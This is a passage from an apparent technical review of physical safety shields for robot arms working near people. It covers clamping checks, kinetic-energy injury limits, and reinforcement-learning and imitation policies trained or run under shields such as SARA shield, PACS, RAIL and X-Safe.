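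These rules alone would rarely help when a person works close to the robot, because someone assembling parts on a table can always reach the table. SARA shield therefore uses three more ways to rule out clamping.

One way to rule out clamping is to check the size of the gap. If the space between the gripper and the table stays wider than the person's forearm, the gripper cannot clamp the forearm there. The shield uses 95th-percentile body dimensions from a German standard, so someone has to tell the system when an unusually large person works beside the arm.

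Another is the direction of motion. A link that is moving away from the table cannot clamp anything against it, but checking only the nearest point is not enough. A tilting link can lift its lower end while its other end comes down on a hand. The shield therefore computes a lower limit on the speed at which any point of the link's capsule moves away from the surface:

- slowest speed = u − (r + L) · w

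Here u is the speed at which one end of the capsule's axis moves away from the surface, r is the capsule's radius, L is the length of the axis, and w is the rate at which the link tilts relative to the surface. Suppose one end of the axis rises at 0.3 metres per second, the axis is 0.4 metres long and the radius is 0.06 metres. If the link tilts at 0.5 rad/s, every point on it rises at 0.07 metres per second or more, and the shield can rule out clamping. At 1 rad/s the lower bound is −0.16 metres per second, so some point might be moving down. The full formula also allows for measurement error and for changes in speed during the interval.

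The third is the robot's design. Manufacturers shape many collaborative arms, or limit their joints, so that certain pairs of links never close on each other. The designer lists these pairs, and the shield skips them.

A gap too wide to clamp one hand may still clamp two. SARA shield therefore merges body parts that could touch each other into a single virtual part, even if they belong to different people. The virtual part's diameter is the sum of the merged parts' diameters, and its energy limit is the lowest of their limits. The shield leaves out pairs that the arm could not clamp together, such as a person's right hand and right forearm.

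### The energy behind a link

The kinetic energy of a moving arm depends on its pose as well as its speed, because an outstretched arm is harder to start and stop than a folded one. For a single joint, the energy is half the moment of inertia times the square of the joint speed. For several joints, the formula is:

- T = ½ · q̇ᵀ · B · q̇

The vector q̇ contains the joint speeds, and the matrix B describes the arm's inertia in its current pose. SARA shield calculates the energy behind a link by setting the speeds of all joints beyond that link to zero. Turning the wrist does not move the elbow, so it adds nothing to an impact at the elbow. The mass of the forearm and gripper still counts because the elbow carries them.

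Earlier methods instead used the reflected mass, which is the arm's effective mass when it hits something at a given point from a given direction. This is difficult to use in a shield because the direction of a contact isn't known in advance. ISO's method uses the payload plus half of the arm's moving mass. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, explain that this value is often too high, which slows the arm unnecessarily, but in some poses it is too low, which could allow a harmful impact.

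The total energy avoids both problems, but it includes motion that would not push into the person. Zanella, Roozing and Califano (2026), in *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation*, measured a reaching motion whose total energy peaked at 1.88 joules, while the energy directed towards the expected contact peaked at 0.24 joules. They limited the energy with a control barrier function, whose value must stay non-negative for safety. A filter changes each motor command as little as possible to keep the value non-negative. The gripper reached 0.14 metres per second with a limit of 0.05 joules on the total energy, and 0.56 metres per second when the same limit applied only to energy directed towards the contact.

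In a handover, such a filter would slow the approach to the hand but leave the arm free to move sideways or withdraw. However, it requires knowing where the contact will occur, and the experiments used directions fixed in advance. A total limit suits SARA shield better, because the person might touch any link from any side.

### From energy to speed

SARA shield takes its limits for blunt surfaces from ISO and its limits for most sharp contacts from experiments on animal tissue. The sharp shapes are a wedge, a thin sheet and an "edge", which is the corner of a pyramid-like block. The designer assigns each link the most dangerous shape it could present. Most links are blunt, but the gripper's shape depends on its fingers and on what it is holding.

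If m is the reflected mass in the direction of contact and T the energy limit, the highest permitted speed in that direction is:

- v = √(2 · T / m)

Thumm and colleagues calculated a reflected mass of 4.26 kilograms for their arm in one test. For a hand clamped by an edge, this gives a speed of √(2 × 0.02 / 4.26), or about 0.10 metres per second. The next table shows other examples with the same mass.

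| Contact | Energy limit | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Hand, edge, constrained | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s |
| Face, blunt, either type | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s |
| Hand, edge, unconstrained | 0.375 J | 0.42 m/s |
| Hand, blunt, either type | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s |
| Chest, blunt, either type | 1.6 J | 0.87 m/s |
| Hand, wedge, unconstrained | 2.0 J | 0.97 m/s |

These speeds apply when all the energy is directed at the person. If the arm is also moving in other ways, the shield limits it to lower speeds.

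The examples show why one speed limit does not suit every contact. ISO's reduced-speed mode limits the arm to 0.25 metres per second. At that speed, a mass of 4.26 kilograms has 0.13 joules of kinetic energy, which is more than six times the limit for a hand clamped by an edge but about a third of the limit for a free hand.

Suppose the gripper in the braking example has an edge and the same reflected mass. It starts at 1.4 metres per second with 4.2 joules of kinetic energy, and braking slows it to 0.42 metres per second in about 0.15 seconds. If the hand is free to move, that is slow enough, so the wrist only has to be 0.78 metres away when braking begins, compared with 0.94 metres for a complete stop. The bigger advantage is that the gripper can keep moving at 0.42 metres per second. If it could clamp the hand, it would have to slow to 0.10 metres per second, which takes 0.20 seconds,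 almost as long as the 0.225 seconds needed to stop.

The limits allow a wedge to hit a free hand with four times as much energy as a blunt surface, because the ISO values for blunt contact are based on the onset of pain, while the values for sharp shapes are based on visible tissue damage. An impact within the wedge limit might therefore still hurt.

The blunt limits are also stricter than they need to be for a free hand. In the model that Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli derive, the arm and the body part are two masses with a spring between them, which represents the tissue. At the moment of greatest compression, the energy in the tissue is:

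- ½ · (m · h / (m + h)) · v²

Here h is the effective mass of the body part, and v is the speed at which the arm and the body part approach each other. ISO gives the hand an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms. When the arm hits the hand at 0.48 metres per second, only about 0.06 joules go into the tissue, an eighth of the limit, because the arm pushes the light hand along. SARA shield does not account for this in blunt contact, so it treats a free hand as if it were clamped.

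The limits are also useful without the shield. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) checks a learned factory robot's motion against them. The peak energy was 0.295 joules, which is below the limit of 0.49 for a hand but above the limit of 0.11 for a face. Meeting the face limit would have required cutting the robot's reduced speed from 70% to about 43% of its normal speed. The robot works below 1.2 metres, where contact with a standing person's head is unlikely.

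### How much work the arm gets done

To compare SARA shield with other methods, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people who each did five tasks for three minutes in the workspace of a stationary arm. The tasks were stacking blocks, building a tower, solving a puzzle, driving in screws and assembling robot modules. They then replayed the 30 recordings in simulation beside an arm that moved back and forth between two points on the table. Efficiency is how much of its path the arm completed relative to an arm that ignored the person.

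| Method | Blunt gripper | Sharp gripper | Provably safe under the paper's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | 38.5% | No |
| Stop at the last possible moment | 59.2% | 59.2% | Yes |
| Limit speed to 0.25 m/s when anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% | 64.5% | No |
| Limit speed according to reflected mass | 83.4% | 80.4% | No |
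| SARA shield, treating every contact as constrained | 82.3% | 82.3% | Yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | 92.5% | Yes |

The fixed zone did so badly because the tasks kept people inside it nearly all the time. It would lose much less where people approach the arm only occasionally. Stopping at the last moment recovered more than half of the arm's work, but the result varied widely between trials, with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, compared with about 6 for SARA shield. The reflected-mass method came closest to SARA shield, but its calculation assumes that the person stands still.

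Thumm and colleagues attribute the rise from 82% to 92% to distinguishing constrained from unconstrained contact. That could explain the gain for a sharp gripper, whose limits are much higher when the hand is free, but not for a blunt gripper, which has the same limits either way and should have gained nothing. Treating every contact as constrained also gave 82.3% for both grippers, which is odd because the constrained limits for a hand are up to 25 times lower for sharp shapes. Either the simulation did not use the published limits throughout, or the two versions of the shield differed in some other way. The code is public, so other researchers could check.

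A trial on a real arm supports the overall advantage. With the gripper set to the edge type, a user did the same tasks in the arm's workspace while it moved. The arm completed 93.7% of its path with SARA shield and 55.9% when it stopped at the last moment. These figures are close to the simulated ones, even though this user could see the arm move and react to it, while the simulation used recordings made with the arm still.

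### Measuring the impacts

Thumm and colleagues then tested whether the arm stays within the limits. For constrained contact, they drove it into a measuring device that imitates the stiffness of different body parts. They measured each combination of four gripper shapes and five body parts five times, and none of the 100 peak forces exceeded its limit. ISO gives no force limits for the sharp shapes, so they had to calculate these from the energy limits. They entered the position of the body part by hand, so the test covered the control of the arm's energy but not the detection of a person.

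In the test of unconstrained contact, the arm struck a pendulum. The trials used five values of the shield's limit, between 0.1 and 0.7 joules, and pendulum masses from 1.1 to 6.1 kilograms. The energy the pendulum received, calculated from the height of its swing, stayed below the limit every time.

This shows that the arm did not pass on too much energy, but not how much energy the arm had. Thumm and colleagues reason that the arm's energy cannot have exceeded the pendulum's, but conservation of energy guarantees only that the pendulum's energy did not exceed the arm's. The arm may keep some of its energy or lose some as heat and vibration. If the two stuck together on impact, a pendulum with the same mass as the arm's reflected mass would receive only a quarter of the arm's energy. At higher speeds the pendulum's energy was well below the limit, which suggests that such losses did occur.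 Calculating the arm's energy from its measured speed at contact and its known inertia would test the claim more directly.

### How good the injury limits are

The energy limits for sharp objects come from tests on dead animals. In *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024) studied constrained contact by dropping weights on pig claws and chicken drumsticks in 468 tests. They chose pig claws because the bones resemble those of human fingers, but slaughterhouses heat the skin, which toughens it. They repeated each condition only three times, too few for statistical analysis.

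They also tested their results on a robot. It pushed a screwdriver at 0.1 metres per second, and a circuit breadboard at 0.2, into pig claws held against a wall. In 29 successful hits, the tools left imprints but broke no skin.

The limits for unconstrained contact are based on 720 impacts between two pendulums, one carrying a pig's foot and the other a sharp object. Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, found that the masses and speeds that caused injury were more than twice as high as in constrained contact. At up to half a metre per second, wedges and sheets never cut the skin. The edge cut it in 16.7% of impacts when the pendulum with the foot had the effective mass of a whole arm, but in none when it had the effective mass of a hand and forearm.

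The later *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (Kirschner, Huber and colleagues, 2026) supports these limits but also shows how uncertain they are. It reports that 1,080 glancing impacts did less damage than perpendicular ones, so basing the limits on perpendicular impacts is cautious. But edges cut the skin in some of the gentlest impacts tested, so the true threshold for glancing impacts may be lower than the reported 0.78 joules. The database uses the 5th percentile of the energies that caused an injury, which leaves some risk, and its values apply only to contact areas of similar size.

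None of these experiments can show bruising, which requires living tissue, and nobody has yet tested human tissue under the same conditions. Kirschner, Huber and colleagues expect human thresholds to be no higher than pig thresholds, so any error probably makes the limits too high. SARA shield also relies on skin elsewhere on the body resembling the skin of a pig's claw. The proof that the arm stays below 0.375 joules is therefore much stronger than the evidence that 0.375 joules will not cut a hand.

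### What the energy test leaves out

SARA shield compares the arm's energy with the limit only at the beginning and end of each time interval, so the energy could briefly be higher in between. With the jerk limit from the braking example and an interval of 6 milliseconds, a joint's speed within the interval could exceed its speed at the endpoints by at most 0.0018 rad/s. This adds about 0.6% to the energy when the gripper moves at 0.42 metres per second, and less than 3% at 0.10 metres per second. A small safety margin would close this gap in the proof.

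A more serious problem is that the arm can keep pushing after the impact. A limit on kinetic energy controls how hard the arm hits, but the motors may still press a trapped hand against the table. In the directional experiments by Zanella and colleagues, the energy filter reduced the peak force on a soft object from 13.4 to 10.3 newtons, but a force of about 9 newtons remained afterwards with or without the filter.

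SARA shield therefore needs a separate system that detects the contact and makes the arm stop pushing. In the tests, a force sensor on the gripper triggered a reaction within 100 milliseconds. In that time, an arm could travel another centimetre at 0.10 metres per second, or nearly five centimetres at 0.48 metres per second. The sensor was at the end of the arm, so a product would need another way to detect a hand trapped behind the elbow, such as measuring the torque in each joint.

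The person's own movement can also make an impact harder. SARA shield computes where people could be if they move at up to 1.6 metres per second in any direction, but its energy test assumes that they do not move into the arm. If a free hand moving at that speed meets a blunt gripper coming the other way at 0.48 metres per second, they collide at 2.08 metres per second. In the two-mass model, about 1.1 joules then go into the tissue, more than twice the limit of 0.49. Stopping the arm would not fully solve this, because the same hand hitting a stationary gripper of that mass would still put about 0.67 joules into the tissue. Most power and force limiting methods also assume that the person does not move into the arm. This is reasonable for someone who reaches out to take an object, but less so for someone who turns round without noticing the arm.

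## Training a policy with the shield in place

A reinforcement learning policy has to try bad actions before it can learn to avoid them. Thumm and Althoff had their simulated arm choose its first 5,000 actions at random. At five actions a second, that is almost 17 minutes of random motion, which would be dangerous beside a real person. With the shield running from the start, the arm can explore this way and still stop before anyone touches it.

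The shield also complicates learning. Suppose the policy chooses to turn a joint by 0.4 radians, a hand comes near, and the shield stops the joint after 0.1 radians. The resulting reward comes from the 0.1-radian turn, even though the policy chose a turn of 0.4 radians.

### Which action to learn from

The learning algorithm stores each step as a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish four ways to fill in this record when the shield has changed the action:

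- the chosen action, with the reward that the executed action earned
- the chosen action, with a penalty subtracted from that reward
- the executed action, with the reward it earned
- two records, one with the chosen action and the penalty, the other with the executed action

They compared these options on a simulated drone that had to hold its position, using five learning algorithms and ten training runs for each. Recording the chosen action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. It also beat the average policy trained without a shield. Recording the executed action helped when the shield moved an unsafe action to the nearest safe one, but did harm when the shield substituted a random safe action. The policy is less likely to have chosen a random substitute itself, and some algorithms assume that all their data come from the current policy.

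When the shield stops the arm, the resulting motion can differ greatly from the one the policy chose. Thumm and Althoff still record the chosen action and add no penalty. Recording the executed action would be awkward because their policy's actions are goal positions. If the shield interrupts a move toward a goal 0.4 radians away, the resulting motion differs from a move to a goal 0.1 radians away.

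### Policy or environment

If the training data records the action the policy chose, the shield is treated as part of the environment. A dangerous action then leads to a poor result, and the learning algorithm needs no changes. If the shield is instead treated as the last stage of the policy, the algorithm must account for how a small change in the chosen action would alter the executed one.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) compare the two approaches for shields that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. They prove that the best achievable reward is the same either way, but learning can proceed differently because many unsafe actions lead to the same safe one. If the shield limits a turn to 0.1 radians, choosing 0.2 or 0.4 produces the same motion and the same reward, so the algorithm gets no sign that 0.2 is closer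 to being safe.

The shield can replace different proposed actions, such as 0.2 and 0.4, with the same safe action. When the shield is part of the environment, a perfect critic (the network that estimates the long-term reward of each action) would rate both proposals equally and give the policy no reason to prefer either. Real critics are imperfect, so the policy may still improve. When the shield is part of the policy, the derivative through the shield is exactly zero for these actions, so they provide no learning signal, however good or bad the critic is. In tests with an algorithm whose policy outputs one fixed action per state, making the shield part of the environment worked clearly better in three of four simulated tasks and about equally well in the fourth.

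One remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, so that choosing 0.4 costs more than choosing 0.2:

- penalty = w · (distance between the chosen and executed actions)²

The weight w sets the strength of the penalty. With similar corrections, the policy version matched or beat the environment version, but it needed 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

A braking shield can cause a similar problem, although it does not select the nearest safe action and none of the four tasks involved a robot arm. If a person blocks the way, the arm may stop in much the same place whether its goal is just behind them or far beyond. Treating the shield as part of the environment is the practical choice here, since a pass-or-fail test has no useful derivative.

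### Training beside a recorded person

Thumm and Althoff trained their policy with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards varied actions as well as success, so the policy keeps exploring. They combined it with hindsight experience replay because an untrained arm rarely reaches its goal and would have few successes to learn from. Hindsight replay adds four copies of each recorded step and replaces the goal in each copy with a position the arm reached later in the same attempt. The policy can then use a failed attempt to learn how to reach the positions the arm did reach.

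The simulated person followed a single motion capture recording of someone walking up to the table and working with a wrench. The simulation varied the person's position by up to 20 centimetres in each direction and the starting time by up to a second. An attempt ended when the arm reached its goal, collided with something or used up 100 actions, which took 20 seconds. Each training run had 6,000 attempts.

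In one experiment, the goal could be anywhere, including where the person stood. In the other, the person blocked the shortest path, so the arm had to go round or wait.

| | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Random goals: dangerous collisions | About 20% of attempts | None |
| Random goals: success at the end of training | About 65% | About 65% |
| Blocked path: dangerous collisions | Almost every attempt in the first half of training, about 25% in the second | None |
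| Blocked path: what the policy learned | Did not learn to get past the person | Learned to go round the person |

With random goals, the shield prevented every dangerous collision without reducing final success, although the unshielded policy learned slightly faster. About 10% of the shielded attempts ended when the recorded person walked into the stationary arm, a contact that speed and separation monitoring permits. Another 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person was in the way.

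The shield helped more when the person blocked the path. A collision ended an unshielded attempt, but a shielded arm stopped and could then try another route, so it had more chances to find one that worked. Thumm and Althoff also tried giving the unshielded policy a large penalty for collisions and letting it act up to 250 times a second, but neither improved its training. The experiment used only one recorded movement, and the person never reacted to the arm, so it is weak evidence about how the policy would behave around other people.

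### Reducing interventions

A policy can learn to head straight for a person and rely on the shield to brake. This is safe, but abrupt stops are unpleasant for people and strain the robot, and recovering from them takes time. One remedy is to penalise interventions, but Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found the penalty difficult to tune. In a simulated navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 had no effect on interventions, while 0.1 made the policy avoid them above all else and perform much worse.

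A constant penalty worked well for Krasowski and colleagues, but their drone only had to hold a safe position, so safety and success rarely conflicted. Penalties that grow with the size of the correction may be easier to use, and Markgraf and colleagues report that they often work better than constant ones, including on real drones. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) found that training with the filter improved final performance and reduced chattering, in which a policy keeps proposing unsafe actions and the filter keeps overriding them.

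Thumm, Pelat and Althoff instead check each action before the arm begins it. The shield tests one small step followed by a stop, while this check tests the entire action followed by a stop. If the action fails, one of two methods changes it:

- Proactive replacement tries random actions until one passes.
- Proactive projection draws a straight line from the gripper to where the action would take it, then moves the goal back to the furthest point the gripper can reach along that line without entering the space the person could occupy. If the gripper is already in that space, the new goal is the nearest point outside it.

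If the method finds no acceptable action within a set number of tries, it chooses a neutral action, such as not moving. The shield keeps running underneath, so a mistake in either method cannot make the arm unsafe. The check covers a longer period than the shield does, so the space the person could occupy is larger. It therefore rejects some actions that the arm could have completed without braking if the person had stayed still.

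Replacement and projection were both tested on a simulated six-jointed arm that had to move its gripper to a target near a person. With the shield alone, the arm needed a failsafe intervention in 2.5% of actions, and in up to 7.5% early in training. Both methods reduced this to about 0.25%. Replacement did not reduce task performance, and projection reduced it slightly. In the navigation tasks, however, replacement was less effective because its random search often failed to find a safe action.

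They also tried a PID-Lagrangian method, which sets a limit on interventions and raises or lowers the penalty to meet it. Even after exhaustive tuning, it never produced a policy that both performed well and needed fewer interventions. Thumm and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the task. The policy's limited inputs may also have contributed. It received the distance from the gripper to the person's head, but not the direction, and nothing about the hands. The proactive methods used the person's full reachable occupancy, which gave them much better information about which motions would cause an intervention.

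In a video demonstration, the trained policies also worked on a real arm, and the proactive methods made the motion smoother. The demonstration did not include measured intervention rates.

### Human-robot gym

Progress on such policies is hard to measure if every group uses its own task, robot and safety rule. Thumm, Trost and Althoff (2023) therefore built *Human-Robot Gym*, a set of eight simulated tasks with seven robot models and a built-in shield. They trained policies for six of the eight tasks. The shield runs 25 times per action in their experiments.

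| Task | Safety mode | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | Speed and separation monitoring | Solved |
| Pick and place | Speed and separation monitoring | Solved |
| Lift an object together | Speed and separation monitoring | Room for improvement |
| Hand an object to a person | Power and force limiting | Room for improvement |
| Take an object from a person | Power and force limiting | Not solved |
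| Stack objects together | Speed and separation monitoring | Not solved |

The simulated people follow 8 to 15 motion capture recordings per task. The recording would otherwise continue even if the robot had not yet done its part, so the software adds a waiting phase. It plays a short stretch of the recording forwards and backwards at varying speeds until the robot catches up.

In pick and place, the best policy succeeded almost every time and outperformed the hand-written program that helped train it. During training, the program suggested an action at every step, and the policy earned extra reward for choosing a similar one. To check whether policies only memorise the recordings, Thumm and colleagues trained one on seven of the nine lifting movements and tested it on the other two. They repeated this with five different splits, and performance was only slightly lower on the unfamiliar movements.

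The researchers attribute the unsolved tasks mainly to difficult manipulation and complex human movement. The shield may also have made handovers harder. This version of the shield requires the arm to slow to 5 millimetres per second before any possible contact, and at that speed the arm takes 20 seconds to cover 10 centimetres. All the policies were trained with the shield, so the results do not show how much of the difficulty it caused.

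### Whether a shielded policy can be optimal

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect safety filter, or shield, does not prevent a policy from becoming as good as the best safe one, even though it rules out some actions.

They consider the largest set of states from which it is possible to avoid failure forever. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the system in that set. A perfect filter has two properties:

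- It always outputs a safe action, whatever the policy chooses.
- It leaves an action unchanged if that action is already safe.

The proof compares two problems. In one, the policy may choose any action a, and the filter converts it to φ(s, a), where s is the current state. In the other, there is no filter, but the policy may choose only safe actions. The best long-term reward V(s) satisfies:

- with the filter: V(s) = max over all a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · E[V(s′)]]
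- with safe actions only: V(s) = max over safe a of [r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, E is the expected value, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A perfect filter outputs exactly the safe actions, so both equations take the maximum over the same actions. Each equation has only one solution, so V(s) is the same in both problems. A policy that is nearly optimal with the filter is therefore just as close to the best safe policy, as long as the filter stays on after training.

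The theorem also requires training to start in the safe set, rewards to be bounded, and the environment and filter to follow fixed rules. It describes the result of learning if the algorithm converges, but not how long that takes. In two driving tasks, Oh and colleagues tested a filter that, much like an arm shield, checks whether the car can still stop after the proposed action. The car never violated a safety limit, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of an unfiltered policy.

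A shield that only brakes blocks every unsafe action as long as its assumptions about the person and the robot hold. Unlike a perfect filter, it also blocks some safe actions, because its reachable sets are over-approximations and it tests only one way of stopping, which is braking along the arm's path. It therefore rejects an action if the arm could not stop in time along that path, even if the arm could stop in time by braking each joint independently.

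The requirement that the rules stay the same is also hard to meet. An arm shield's response depends on the stop it verified in the previous cycle, but a designer can handle this by including that stop in the state. It is harder to account for people who change their behavior as they get used to the robot.

If the rules stay fixed, the same proof supports a weaker conclusion. Replacing "safe actions" with "motions this shield can output" makes the two equations match again. A policy can therefore approach the best performance possible under a braking shield, but it might perform much better under a less restrictive shield, such as one that permits weak contact.

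## Running a pretrained policy under the shield

A reinforcement learning policy can adapt to its shield during training, but an imitation policy usually cannot, because people record the demonstrations without a shield. Many users also start from a large vision-language-action model that someone else has trained. In both cases, the shield first intervenes after the robot is deployed.

A policy trained on demonstrations is reliable only in situations that resemble them. Suppose every demonstration carries a cup to a shelf along nearly the same arc. If a filter pushes the gripper 20 centimetres to the left to avoid someone's elbow, the cameras show a view that no demonstration contained. The next action chunk may then be wrong and take the arm even further from the training data. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem with a vision-language-action model. The filter steered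 the gripper safely past an obstacle but sometimes left it unusually high or far to one side, and the model then moved erratically and never finished the task.

A designer can choose corrections that keep the arm in regions the demonstrations covered, or record demonstrations that cover more of the space.

### Slowing down or steering away

PACS, the shield for action chunks, brakes along the path the policy planned. A filter with a control barrier function instead computes the nearest safe command, which may point in a different direction.

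The designer first chooses a function h that measures safety, such as the gap between the gripper and an obstacle. The filter then limits how fast h may shrink:

- rate of change of h ≥ −α · h

Hu and colleagues set α to 10 per second. A gap of 5 centimetres may then shrink at up to 0.5 metres per second, and a gap of 1 centimetre at up to 0.1. The permitted approach speed falls towards zero as the gap closes, so the gripper never reaches the obstacle. Among the commands that meet this condition, the filter picks the command u closest to the policy's velocity command v:

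- minimise ‖u − v‖², subject to the condition on h

Suppose the gap is 1 centimetre, and the policy commands 0.3 metres per second towards the obstacle and 0.2 sideways. The next table compares the two corrections when both reduce the approach speed to the same value.

| | Towards the obstacle | Sideways | Angle from the direct line to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's command | 0.30 m/s | 0.20 m/s | 34° |
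| Barrier filter | 0.10 m/s | 0.20 m/s | 63° |
| Braking on the path | 0.10 m/s | 0.07 m/s | 34° |

The barrier filter makes the gripper slide round the obstacle. That helps if the goal is behind the obstacle, but each correction takes the arm further from the policy's path. The filter can also make the arm retreat. If a hand approaches at 0.5 metres per second and the gap is 1 centimetre, a filter that uses the hand's speed has to move the gripper away at 0.4 metres per second.

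The guarantee assumes that the arm can carry out these commands. With α at 10, a gripper approaching at the highest permitted speed has to decelerate at ten times its current speed per second, which is 14 m/s² at the 1.4 m/s used in the braking example. The joint in that example can slow the gripper by only 7 m/s². A designer can choose a smaller α or include the acceleration limits in the model. A braking shield avoids the problem by checking in advance that the arm can complete its stop.

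### PACS in simulation

Römer and colleagues first tested PACS on three simulated tasks: lifting a cube, putting a can in a bin, and fitting a square nut over a peg. A ball moving across the table in fixed patterns took the place of a person. They trained a diffusion policy on 200 demonstrations per task and ran each method 100 times on each task. The table shows the share of runs in which the policy completed the task.

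| | Cube | Can | Nut | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original gripper control, no filter | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Joint control, shield switched off | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Joint control, barrier filter | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| PACS, no contact while moving | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| PACS, weak contact allowed | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

Braking barely changed average success, which with PACS was within two percentage points of the result with the shield switched off. The larger loss came from converting the policy's gripper movements into the joint angles PACS needs. This conversion alone cut average success from 0.91 to 0.70 and more than halved it in the nut task. Römer and colleagues suspect small inaccuracies in the conversion. Anyone who adds PACS to a policy trained on gripper movements may face the same loss, which a policy that outputs joint angles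 avoids.

The barrier filter's score of 0.04 comes from one design, first published in 2022 for a food preparation robot. The score shows how badly steering can disrupt a policy when an obstacle keeps crossing the workspace. Later barrier filters did much better around stationary objects.

### PACS on a real arm

The real-arm experiments used policies that output joint angles directly. The three tasks, described at the beginning, were sorting blocks beside a person, taking a block from a moving hand, and feeding. Each figure comes from 30 runs.

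| Task and policy | Success without shield | Success with PACS | Time in violation without shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 0.77 | 0.80 | 67% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 1.00 | 0.97 | 32% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 0.77 | 0.80 | 41% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 0.63 | 0.63 | 85% |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.80 | 56% |

With PACS, the time in violation fell to zero in every task. Success barely changed, though 120 runs per condition are too few to rule out a true loss of about nine percentage points.

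The experiment counted violations by the shield's own criterion, so the count of zero is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. The result does confirm that the software ran fast enough and that the arm always had a verified stop available. But if the assumed hand speed were too low, the shield and the violation count would both be wrong in the same way. Measuring contact forces or adding a second tracking system would provide an independent check. The feeding task used a printed face, and a real person replaced it only in a separate demonstration.

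PACS needs a policy that does not observe joint speeds, because slowing the arm would otherwise give the policy unfamiliar inputs. Leaving out the speed reading may not be enough, because a policy that receives several consecutive images or positions can infer speed from them. The simulated policy received positions from the last two time steps, yet braking did not reduce its success, so some indirect information about speed seems tolerable.

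Römer and colleagues also ran the sorting task on the real arm with the barrier filter. The policy completed 43% of runs, compared with 80% under PACS. Plots of the gripper's path show that the barrier filter often pushed it outside the region the demonstrations covered. When the policy recovered, it usually took a few seconds. They also tested whether PACS slows the arm unnecessarily when nobody is in the workspace. The policy succeeded in 93% of runs with or without PACS, but it finished faster with PACS, in 21.7 seconds rather than 25.2, because the trajectory planner carries out each chunk as fast as the joint limits allow.

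### When braking leaves the arm stuck

When an arm brakes for a person reaching across a table, it can usually continue within seconds, once the person withdraws. But if the shield stops the arm in front of a box left on the planned path, the policy computes a new chunk from nearly the same images and may choose the same blocked path again, so the arm can wait there indefinitely. Römer and colleagues designed PACS for moving obstacles and leave stationary ones to future work.

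*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) calls an action a "safe dead end" if it passes the immediate safety check but leaves the policy no way to finish the task safely, even if another controller could. The paper's program, VICS, leaves the policy unchanged. When an alarm indicates trouble, VICS scores several actions the policy might take by how likely the policy is to choose each one, how safe it looks, and whether it seems to leave a way to finish. In six simulated settings, this lowered the average safety cost by between 1.9% and 57.5%, and the success rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the unmodified policy's. VICS makes harm less frequent, but it does not model how a person could move and puts no limit on collisions.

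The backup planner in *RAIL* offers one way to get a stuck arm moving again. The arm executes part of a chunk only if the motion is collision-free and the planner can find a stopping manoeuvre to follow it. These manoeuvres may leave the policy's path, so after a stop the policy may try again from a slightly different position.

In a simulated task, the arm had to pick a can out of a cluttered bin. *RAIL* reduced a diffusion policy's success from 78% to 68%, but the share of runs that succeeded without a collision rose from 58% to 68%. The unfiltered policy had often succeeded by pushing the clutter aside, which the filter does not allow. Episodes took nearly twice as long, 1,385 steps instead of 723, because the policy and the filter repeatedly conflicted. The benefit depended on the policy. With ACT, another imitation policy that outputs action chunks, collision-free success fell from 62%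 to 58%.

The guarantee covers the whole arm, but only for stationary obstacles at known positions. It also relies on a limit on joint acceleration, which the researchers estimated from the demonstrations and increased by a small margin. The method is currently too slow to use around people. On a real arm, each plan took 0.42 seconds, and a hand moving at 2 metres per second covers 84 centimetres in that time.

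### Shrinking actions near obstacles

Action masking limits a policy to actions inside a region that software has found to be safe. *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) builds this region from nearby joint positions. It picks 1,024 of them at random and tests each for collisions in a simulator. It then cuts away the parts of the region where it found collisions and repeats the test with new samples until few enough of them collide.

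The mask shortens each action without changing its direction in joint space. If a joint can normally turn 0.015 radians in one step but the safe region extends only 0.006 radians in that direction, the mask multiplies every action in that direction by 0.4. An action of 0.015 becomes 0.006, and an action of 0.005, which was already safe, becomes 0.002. The arm therefore slows down well before it reaches an obstacle. If the program cannot find a good enough region within 12 rounds, a fallback controller moves the arm towards the middle of the region found so far, away from the obstacles.

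Beaudin and colleagues compared X-Safe with *RAIL* on the same can task, over 200 episodes.

| | Success | Time steps in collision |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy alone | 73% | 31% |
| With *RAIL* | 53% | 0.8% |
| With X-Safe | 66% | 0.04% |

The original experiments with *RAIL* had no collisions and a smaller loss of success, so the two set-ups must have differed. A second test gives more direct evidence against plain stopping. When the researchers replaced X-Safe's fallback with one that only stops the arm, success fell from 66% to 44% because the arm got stuck close to obstacles. The fallback had been active in only about 4% of time steps.

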